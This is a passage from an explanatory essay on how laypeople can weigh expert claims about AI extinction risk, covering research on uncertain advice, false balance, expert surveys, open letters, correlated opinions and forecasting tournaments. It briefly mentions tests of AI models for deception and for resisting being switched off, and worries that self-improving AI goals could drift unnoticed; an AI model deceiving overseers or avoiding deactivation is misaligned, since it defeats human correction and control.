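How an expert admits uncertainty seems to matter more. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often picked the one whose advice was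 uncertain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added the word "probably".

Someone can be confident in their judgement without claiming to know what will happen, as when a weather forecaster firmly says that the chance of rain is 60%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is also uncertain advice, however frightening it sounds, because it leaves open whether the catastrophe will occur.

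The same researchers, Gaertig and Simmons (2023), later tested whether uncertainty changes what people do with advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied* reports 12 studies with 17,615 people, who earned more for accurate predictions. Most of the studies were about sports, one was about COVID-19 deaths and one was about other people's preferences. Participants made a prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. For example, some participants read that the model's best guess was that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

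In 11 of the 12 studies, people who saw the range followed the advice more, though not always by enough to rule out chance. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good, so a range can make poor advice more convincing as well as good advice. Listeners who have learned to distrust certainty could be misled by a made-up number with a plausible margin of error.

Vague wording is a different matter. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only a figure, some also read a range, and some read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings, with higher figures meaning more uncertainty or more trust:

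| | Figure alone | With a range | With vague words |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the figure seem less certain but did not reliably lower trust in it. The vague words lowered trust in the figure by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28.

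The readers' reaction to the vague words can be defended. The range for unemployment ran from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, within 5% of the estimate, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" could mean nearly anything. But a second experiment suggests that people weren't thinking carefully about the size of the error, since doubling or halving the range made no reliable difference to how uncertain the figure seemed. That experiment confirmed that vague words reduce trust in the figure, but did not confirm that they reduce trust in the source.

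In an experiment with 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found that giving a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly lower trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. In the older studies summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

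People's habits of thought may explain some of these differences. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports experiments on financial advice, product performance and sports in which participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless certainty seemed possible in that situation. It is hardly possible to be certain whether AI could kill everyone, so reflective listeners may discount a speaker for the same certainty that impresses others.

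### Stated uncertainty and open disagreement

An expert who says "between 5% and 20%" conveys uncertainty, and in a sense so does a news story in which two experts contradict each other, but audiences react to the two very differently. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications describing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It sorts the messages by whether they mentioned gaps in knowledge, gave a range or probability, reported disagreement, or pointed out that science can always change.

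Disagreement did the most harm, lowering belief in the message or trust in its source in 17 of the 48 publications, and Gustafson and Rice concluded that it never helped. Ranges and probabilities either helped or made no difference, and results for the other two kinds were mixed. The review's table includes exceptions to both clear patterns. In a study of electromagnetic fields, reported disagreement improved people's impression of the state of scientific knowledge, and in a study of chemical hazards, ranges raised trust but lowered perceived expertise. Many of the experiments were also small, so the general pattern is more reliable than any one result.

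It is reasonable for listeners to become less sure of a claim when they learn that experts really disagree about it, though communicators call this effect "harm". Gustafson and Rice make a similar point in explaining the pattern. Of the four kinds of message, only reported disagreement gives direct evidence against a claim, because it implies that someone competent rejects the claim.

For AI, this suggests that Hubinger loses little credibility by giving a probability instead of a certainty, and much more when the next paragraph quotes Abbass disagreeing with him. Experts can choose how they express doubt, but not whether their colleagues disagree in public. How much that disagreement should count depends on how many experts are on each side.

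### What overclaiming cost during COVID-19

Experts or officials who sound surer than the evidence allows may lose support or trust when events prove them wrong. In May and June 2020, Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, ran five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but when projections were later reversed, that gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall.

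Emphasising uncertainty also eroded trust in some contexts, and criticism of the science did more damage when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans. Kreps and Kriner still recommend acknowledging uncertainty, partly because it is more accurate. Their results suggest that overstatement can win agreement now at the risk of losing some trust later.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported a similar trade-off in 2021, from experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, while others openly described the vaccine's good features or its drawbacks. Openness about the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

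If this carries over to AI, an expert who admits the weak points of her argument will persuade fewer people today. Experts who want rapid action and experts who want to reassure the public therefore both have a reason to leave the weak points out, so it makes sense for listeners to be a little wary when either presents a case with no weaknesses. The comparison with COVID-19 fails in one respect, though. The public learned within weeks that a projection had been wrong, so the experts who made it could lose trust while people still remembered what they had said.

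### The Harvard audience

At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares gave a confident warning about AI in a talk of about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes afterward, raising objections he had collected beforehand, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions.

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them. Participants chose among seven probability bands for extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The reported rise from 50% to 70% comes from the midpoints of those bands. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 chose the same band both times. Of the rest, 29 chose a higher band afterwards and six chose a lower one.

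After about an hour of discussion, the 15 newcomers had raised their risk estimates by 12 percentage points on average. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed theirs, both downwards. The newcomers also became surer of their answers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the objections raised in the conversation. The experts may also have already heard Soares's arguments and taken account of them, and so had no reason to change their answers. Only two people changed their answers, so neither explanation has much support. The newcomers' rise doesn't show that they were gullible, since people should change their minds when they first hear a good argument.

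Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the general upward shift in the audience's answers. The ratio compares a real tendency to move up with changes that were equally likely in both directions. It does not measure how likely the catastrophe is, and a talk full of errors could have produced the same figure.

The study has serious limits beyond its self-selected audience and Soares's co-authorship. Half of the attendees already put the risk at around 50% or more before the talk. The study had no control group that took the survey twice without hearing the talk, and none that heard someone else argue the opposite case. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have given a higher number because the speaker they had just heard plainly wanted one.

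Most importantly, the event did not vary how sure Soares sounded. To learn whether his certainty persuaded anyone, researchers would have to present the same argument to two audiences, telling one that everyone will die and the other that there is, say, a 30% chance of it. They would also need a confident and a hesitant sceptic. Until someone does this, the confidence heuristic and the arguments themselves are both plausible explanations for part of the shift.

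### What a probability of doom conveys

People in the field often call the probability of an AI catastrophe *p(doom)*. A stated p(doom) leaves out a good deal, but it conveys how strongly the speaker believes a catastrophe will happen. It can be more informative than a word like "likely", which people interpret differently, and it lets listeners compare experts who mean the same event.

An expert's stated probability can omit the condition it depends on. The Harvard survey question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely without outside intervention. Suppose a respondent put the risk of catastrophe at 70% on that assumption and at 10% if governments stepped in, and thought the two scenarios equally likely. Her overall estimate would be the average, 40%. If she told a friend only "70%", the friend would think her overall estimate was higher than it is. AI researchers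 who answered a similar question in 2023 without that assumption gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares list the assumption as one of several possible reasons the two surveys' results differ.

The number also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. For example, one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another, which is bent, has never been tossed. It is reasonable to give both a 50% chance of landing heads. If each then lands heads ten times in a row, the first coin's chance of heads rises only to about 50.5%. The bent coin's rises to 11 in 12, or about 92%, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely beforehand. The second estimate changes more because there were no earlier tosses behind it.

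Experts who give a 10% chance of catastrophe can differ in how firmly they hold that estimate. One may have weighed the arguments for years and expect to stay near 10% whatever next year's models can do. Another may have picked a number that felt neither negligible nor overwhelming, and could be at 1% or 50% a year later. A range helps only if the expert explains it, because "between 1% and 30%" might describe the spread of her colleagues' opinions, the values she moves between on different days, or the results of different assumptions.

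When predictions are tested quickly, as with football scores, listeners can see which experts are overconfident. Predictions of catastrophe get almost no such feedback. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the decade passes safely, which the experts had given chances of 90% and 99.9%, the listener should lower her probability that the first expert was right only from 50% to about 47%.

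A decade without a catastrophe would be strong evidence only against someone who had been nearly certain of disaster by a particular date. It would be weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares if nobody had built a superintelligence, because the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a condition and gives no date. It would also make anyone who had been sure of safety look more accurate than they were. If the true risk were 10%, someone who called it zero would still look right nine times out of ten.

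### Questions for a confident expert

Events won't reveal experts' false certainty in time, so listeners have to look for it in what the experts say. Few laypeople will get to question Hinton or LeCun, but journalists do, and long interviews and essays often answer the questions a layperson would ask.

When asked how sure they are, an expert should give a number or a range for a stated event by a stated date. It helps to ask about several claims, such as whether companies will build superintelligence, whether anyone could control it and whether it would kill people. Palmeira and Heath found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions. This makes some sense, because a person who knows a subject should know some parts of it better than others. If someone is 95% sure of everything, the listener learns little from any one figure.

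Laypeople can ask what evidence an expert's confidence rests on. A researcher may be relying on tests she ran herself, on an argument about how a future system would behave, or on what her colleagues think. All three can be good reasons, but the last adds little for a listener who has already heard from the colleagues. The same question applies to Abbass, who says the situation is controllable. He might be thinking of today's systems, whose failures people can study, or of systems nobody has built yet.

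A layperson can ask an expert what would change his mind. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could answer this, since they agreed that tests of whether AI systems can avoid deactivation would shift their estimates. A good answer names something that could happen within a few years and says roughly how far the estimate would move. An expert who can't think of anything would apparently say the same thing whatever the evidence showed, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it is very weak evidence, whether he is sure of doom or of safety.

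**Where have you been wrong?** Nearly everyone who has made predictions about AI has made bad ones, so a mistake should not disqualify an expert, but how sure he was at the time matters. The witnesses who got a detail wrong after admitting doubt lost little credibility. An expert who gave a failed prediction a 60% chance deserves similar leniency, but one who called it certain deserves it only if he can explain what he has changed since. Checking at least one of his answers against what he wrote at the time is worthwhile, particularly if he sounds so sure that checking seems unnecessary.

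## Estimating how many experts agree

Readers of a news story that quotes Hubinger and Abbass learn that at least one qualified person holds each view, but not whether their colleagues split evenly or overwhelmingly side with one of them. Knowing how their colleagues split would guide a layperson better than either man's confidence. The share of relevant experts who accept a claim is the *consensus* on it. Most of what psychologists know about how people estimate a consensus comes from research on climate change, where the share is close to 100%.

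### The gateway belief model

In 2015 Sander van der Linden and his colleagues proposed that people's estimate of scientific agreement is a gateway to their other beliefs about the climate. In their model, learning that 97% of climate scientists think humans are warming the planet raises a person's estimate of the agreement. The higher estimate makes her more inclined to believe that warming is real and caused by people, and to worry about it. Belief and worry then make her more willing to support public action. In the team's experiment with about 1,100 Americans, reading the 97% figure raised estimates of the agreement by roughly 13 percentage points more than reading something unrelated did.

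*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with 10,527 people recruited through social media. Before reading anything, participants guessed on average that 85% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. One group then read the 97% figure. A second group read that figure and that 88% of experts surveyed call climate change a crisis. A control group read neither. The table gives the difference between each of the first two groups and the control group, in standard deviations.

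| | 97% figure | 97% and 88% figures |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the consensus | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.02 |

People readily accepted the figure for how many experts agree, but their own beliefs changed at most about a fifth as much as their estimates did. The effect on support for action could easily be zero. Participants on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they had started further from the truth. This should reassure anyone who, like Kahan, feared that such messages harden opposition.

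Kahan also objected that, in his reanalysis of the 2015 data, people who had read the message did not reliably end up more convinced, or more supportive of action, than the control group. Van der Linden's team replied that the model predicts an indirect effect, which shrinks at each step from the message to the estimated consensus, to belief, and then to support. The reply is fair, but the experiment randomised only the message. The evidence that a higher estimate of the consensus causes belief, and that belief causes support, is correlational, and general trust in science could raise all three. Većkalov and colleagues didn't measure every belief beforehand, so they couldn't test these steps either.

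Another group of critics, led by the sociologist Warren Pearce, argued in 2017 that agreement about the cause of global warming doesn't show what to do about it. This objection matters more for AI, where experts agree much less about causes and people are already arguing about what to do.

### One expert from each side

News stories often create *false balance* by presenting two sides as equal when most experts are on one of them. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, tested its effect in 2016. He told all his participants how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, but only some also read a comment from one expert on each side.

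The comments gave readers no new information, since anyone who knows that two experts in a hundred dissent can work out that a dissenter could be quoted. Yet people who read the comments thought the experts agreed less in general, and distinguished less clearly between issues on which the experts were nearly unanimous and issues that divided them. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement on the near-unanimous issues to guide government policy. Readers of AI news are usually worse off than Koehler's participants, because they see the two comments without the count of experts on each side.

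A few dissenters can also influence people more than their number warrants. In a survey experiment published in 2014, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest scientific dissent reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. Većkalov and colleagues mention dissent as one possible reason the 88% figure added nothing, since it implies that about one expert in eight disagrees. But their participants had already guessed 84%, so the figure could correct their estimates only slightly.

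This gives anyone who wants the public to ignore a problem an easy strategy, which is to put a few dissenters on camera. Allchin (2021), in *Who Speaks for Science?*, argues that people who reject accepted science mostly trust science, but trust the wrong spokespeople for it. He gives the example of New Madrid, Missouri, which closed its schools because a man with no relevant expertise had predicted an earthquake for 3 December 1990.

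A story that pairs a worried AI researcher with a sceptic, though, is false balance only if expert opinion is lopsided. The format certainly leaves out people in the middle, because the reporter needs one speaker for each side. Some of Field's respondents, for example, thought catastrophic risks were both worth researchers' concern and generally overstated.

### Two statements about COVID-19

Experts who think the press has misrepresented the balance of opinion sometimes collect signatures. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two groups did so in the same month.

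Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard launched the Great Barrington Declaration on 4 October 2020. They argued that lockdowns were doing grave harm, especially to the poor, and that people at low risk of dying should live normally and build up immunity through infection while society concentrated on protecting the old and vulnerable. The John Snow Memorandum, published in *The Lancet* ten days later, called herd immunity through infection a dangerous fallacy. It argued that uncontrolled spread among the young would reach the vulnerable too, and that nobody had shown that infection gave lasting protection.

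Anyone could sign the declaration online, and it gathered more than 900,000 names. The organisers counted about 16,000 medical and public health scientists and 47,000 medical practitioners among them, but signatories stated their own professions, and journalists found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the doctors. The memorandum collected about 6,900 signatures from scientists, researchers and health professionals.

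The signature totals were weak evidence of what experts thought. The declaration led by more than a hundred to one overall and by more than two to one among scientists, but nobody recorded how many people had seen each text and declined to sign. The world has more than ten million doctors, so even 47,000 genuine signatures from doctors would represent under half a percent of them. The key signatories of the two texts were also about equally eminent, measured by citations. In 2022 John Ioannidis of Stanford, himself a critic of lockdowns, found that 21 of the declaration's 47 original key signatories (45%) were among the most cited scientists in their fields, as were 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44%).

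The lists did show that there were serious scientists on each side. Measuring the share who held each view would have required asking a random sample of epidemiologists about both texts. Even then, the answers would have been hard to interpret, because each text combined factual claims about immunity with a judgement about which harms were worth accepting, and signing meant endorsing both.

### Open letters about AI

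The best-known statement on AI catastrophe avoids this last problem because it is one sentence long. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and engineers had signed it when it came out, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei.

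In early June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults. It estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed, with most of the rest neutral. Its follow-up with a new sample, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that the most common reason for disagreeing, which 36% of those who disagreed mentioned, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that AI was not a threat yet. So many of the people who disagreed with the statement were rejecting the comparison with nuclear war.

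An expert's signature is just as hard to interpret. The signed sentence contains no probability, so an expert who put the risk at 1% and one who put it at 90% could both honestly sign it. An expert who refused might think the risk negligible, or real but less urgent than climate change.

Signatories of later letters asked for more. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Like the Great Barrington Declaration, it was open to everyone, and it passed 100,000 signatures. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, is more useful for counting experts because all 1,171 signatories work for companies building the most advanced AI, including Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort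 to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), one of their central worries is that the goals of self-improving AI could diverge from what its developers intended without anyone noticing.

Even here, people signed for different reasons. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the leading labs are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger's comment starts from the condition "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", which commits her to much less. The companies also have many thousands of employees, some of whom may never have seen the letter or may have worried about what their managers would think.

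Campaigners nonetheless cite such lists as proof of agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) begins its case for a treaty with a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It cites the CAIS statement and a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The other 62% gave a lower chance. Whether a 5% chance of extinction is a significant threat is a value judgment, and many people would say it is. But the 38% figure doesn't show that researchers agree on how large the risk is.

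A few hundred signatures are weak evidence of how many experts agree, because the field is so large. Researchers at University College London found 165,226 people who had written AI papers between 2020 and early 2024. If only 1% of them had been seriously alarmed, that would have been about 1,650 people, more than four times the number on the original list. CAIS could probably have found 350 willing signatories whether 1% or 60% of the field agreed with it, so the list's likelihood ratio for the higher figure over the lower one is close to 1.

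### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey puts the same question to people who would never sign a letter. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is an opinion about policy that researchers could hold because they worry about extinction or about jobs, so it can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

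The best-documented attempt to get a probability is a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Grace's organisation gives the response rate as 15%. The general question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

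The survey randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of the question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. Asking about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's *inability to control* advanced AI raised it to 10%. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but as a group the researchers gave the narrower outcome twice the probability of the broader one. Their answers about dates were even odder. They gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when all occupations could be fully automated, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

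Some researchers objected to the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear extinction. If many others declined for the same reason, the results would be too pessimistic. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, and that her team paid participants so that unconcerned people would also take part. She adds that the median was still 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who were therefore unlikely to be campaigners.

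This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it weakens the survey in another way. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same number as everyone else, that number may not reflect much expertise. Many people would write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The 85% who didn't reply also remain a problem. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or more, but if only a fifth of the non-respondents would have done so, the share among everyone invited could be as low as about a quarter. Grace's comparisons make that unlikely but don't rule it out.

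O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London, distrust any question that asks researchers to forecast. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Of those who answered, only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Another 4% named alignment and control, which the coders counted separately, though some of those people may have had catastrophe in mind.

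| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 | 1,090 |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 | 111 |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar | Greatest single worry | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? |
| Answer | Median 5% | 3% name existential risk | 77% agree |

One person could easily have given all three answers without being inconsistent, by putting the risk at 5%, thinking that colleagues ought to work on it, and worrying most about deepfakes. Yet a newspaper could report the first column as "AI researchers fear extinction" and the second as "AI researchers don't fear extinction". The second column is evidence against the idea that extinction dominates researchers' thinking, but it can't show that they consider extinction improbable, because the question allowed only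 one answer.

Specialists in AI risk don't agree on priorities either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked. Dangerous capabilities, one of the areas closest to catastrophe, was picked by 21.6%, the same share as the loss of a shared sense of reality. The five-year horizon probably made experts less likely to pick slower dangers.

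### Experts and the public

The public underestimates how worried experts are about climate change, but with AI the gap seems to be reversed. The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison covered 1,013 American AI experts, identified through AI conference programmes, and 5,410 ordinary adults. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. Half of the public and 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with majorities of both more worried that the government would do too little than too much. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their global sample of researchers with an official British poll, with 87% of the researchers and 57% of the British public thinking that AI's benefits match or outweigh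 its risks.

These questions are about AI in general, and someone optimistic about its effects on medicine and jobs can still fear extinction. But the few figures on extinction also show more worry among the public than among researchers. In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities also asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%. The median is three times the researchers' 5%, even though the poll asked about a narrower event that excludes disempowerment and has a deadline.

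This reverses the usual use of the gateway model. Telling the public that the median researcher says 5% would show the typical person that experts are less alarmed than she is, and might calm her. The many people who answered 1% would learn that experts are more alarmed than they are. No one seems to have tested this in an experiment. Anyone who does will have to decide whether to report the median (5%), the mean (16%) or the share of researchers who said at least 10% (38%). All three accurately summarize the same survey, but each would leave a different impression.

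### How many independent opinions a list contains

Surveys and letters can also lead people to treat each expert's opinion as independent. If 350 people each examined the evidence alone and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be very persuasive. But the people who signed the CAIS statement had often read the same papers, worked at the same few companies and attended the same conferences, and some presumably signed because they saw Hinton's name. If one is mistaken, the others are probably mistaken in the same way.

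Statisticians can put a number on this. Suppose that n experts each estimate something, and that any two experts' errors correlate at r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. Averaging the estimates cancels out only the errors that the experts don't share. The average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent opinions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 350 signatories and r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 349 × 0.3, or 105.7, so the signatories count as about 3.3 independent experts. Adding more names barely raises that number. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would also count as about 3.3, and no group could exceed 1 divided by 0.3. Adding experts from a separate tradition helps much more. Ten experts whose errors correlate with one another at 0.3, but not with those of the 350, would count as 2.7 on their own and bring the total to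 about 6.

The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that their errors scatter around the truth rather than leaning one way. Real experts break all three assumptions. The formula also applies to averaged estimates, whereas a signature can only record agreement. The value r = 0.3 is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the errors of extinction forecasts before the event. With r = 0.05, the 350 would count as 19.

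The correlation that matters is between the experts' *errors*, since their opinions can agree closely because they are all right. Astronomers agree on the date of the next eclipse, and no one should count them as a single expert for that reason. To discount a consensus, a sceptic needs some reason to think that its members would go wrong together. For AI safety researchers, the reason might be that they came into the field through the same fellowships and the same few books. The same discount applies to machine-learning professors who learned from each other that talk of extinction is hype.

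Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. The models are an extreme case of opinions that aren't independent, because they learned from much of the same text, including a good deal of commentary on this question. If their errors correlated at 0.9, the 241 models would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent opinions.

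### When a consensus deserves trust

An outsider can't learn from a count of experts, even a discounted one, whether their field is healthy. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes studies cases where scientists went wrong to find what separates a reliable consensus from a mistaken one. She concludes that outsiders should look for real agreement among the experts, based on evidence from long study of the world. The field should be open to more than one method, and diverse enough for someone to notice its members' shared assumptions. Its members should invite criticism and be humble about what they don't know.

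AI researchers plainly fail the first test on the size of the risk. They come closer to passing it on more modest claims. Field found that 77% of his respondents accepted one such claim, although only one in ten of the people he emailed replied.

There is plenty of evidence about some steps in the argument but none about others. Researchers test today's models for deception and for resistance to being switched off, but they still have to extrapolate to predict what a system far beyond human ability would do.

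Oreskes's warning about method comes from geology. American geologists rejected continental drift for decades, partly because the theory didn't come from the kind of patient fieldwork they respected. The AI dispute is similar, in that one side distrusts long theoretical arguments and the other distrusts forecasts from past rates of change. A layperson can't know which side is making the geologists' mistake, but should be wary of any expert who dismisses a whole kind of evidence.

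Her example of why diversity matters is the nineteenth-century theory that higher education would damage women's ability to have children, which seemed more convincing to a profession made up almost entirely of men. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 81% of the researchers were men. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. There is less evidence about extinction, and it is mixed. Women were about a third less likely than average to answer Grace's survey, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to answer, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was higher. AI Impacts infers that a perfectly representative survey would, if anything, have put the risk higher.

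Criticism is the field's greatest strength and also where it is most fragile. Sceptics and worriers attack each other's arguments in public every week, which doesn't happen in many sciences. But a few companies hold the most capable systems, and outsiders can't repeat experiments on models they can't access. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that the room for open discussion between researchers and the public may close as AI research moves into private hands.

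## Checking past predictions against what happened

The number of experts who hold a view doesn't show whether they tend to be right. A record of their past predictions is better evidence of that, and a layperson can read it without following the arguments behind the predictions. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about where it was heading, and wondered what the word "expert" could mean (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from nearly 300 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend will continue.

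Laypeople seldom have a record like Tetlock's to consult, because most public predictions are too vague to score. "AI will soon transform medicine" has no date, and someone who calls an event "a real possibility" can claim success whatever happens. Even when a prediction is precise enough to score, usually nobody keeps track of the results, and forecasters remind their audience of their successes more often than their failures. Some forecasters are also right by luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average about one of them gets all ten right, and anyone who looks only at successes will mistake that person's luck for skill.

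### What people do with an adviser's record

Psychologists study advice by having participants make an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate, and letting them revise their own. The revision shows how much weight they gave the advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies that measured this weight and a fourth that measured how much people would pay for advice. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They formed a view of an adviser quickly but revised it unevenly, so advisers could probably lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. According to a summary of this research quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, people usually give roughly 70% of the weight to their own opinion and 30% to the other person's, so someone who guesses 100 and hears 200 would end up at about 130. The split changes when people can see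 that one of the two knows more.

It can be reasonable to lose more trust in an adviser after a mistake than you gain after a success. Suppose good advisers get an easy question right 90% of the time and poor ones 60%. A right answer is 1.5 times as likely to come from a good adviser, but a wrong answer is four times as likely to come from a poor one, so one mistake outweighs three successes. On hard questions, where good advisers are right 60% of the time and poor ones 50%, a mistake counts for hardly more than a success. Questions about the future of AI are hard, so a listener who stops trusting an expert after one bad forecast is probably overreacting.

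According to *Trust is a two way street*, people are reluctant to follow advisers who have been inaccurate, and they have to rely on other signals, such as confidence, when they don't know an adviser's accuracy. Participants in the weight-guessing experiments did this. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute has done more than anyone to show how accurate experts have been.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

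From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or extinction risk in general, and the rest were superforecasters, who had earned that title by predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants forecast the risks to humanity up to 2100 along with dozens of nearer-term events, explained their reasoning in teams, and could earn money by persuading others.

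In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist puts the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. These are their median probabilities that AI will have caused extinction by each date:

| By the end of | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
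| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' figure for the period up to 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Estimates differed far more within each group, and one superforecaster's was about 100 billion times another's.

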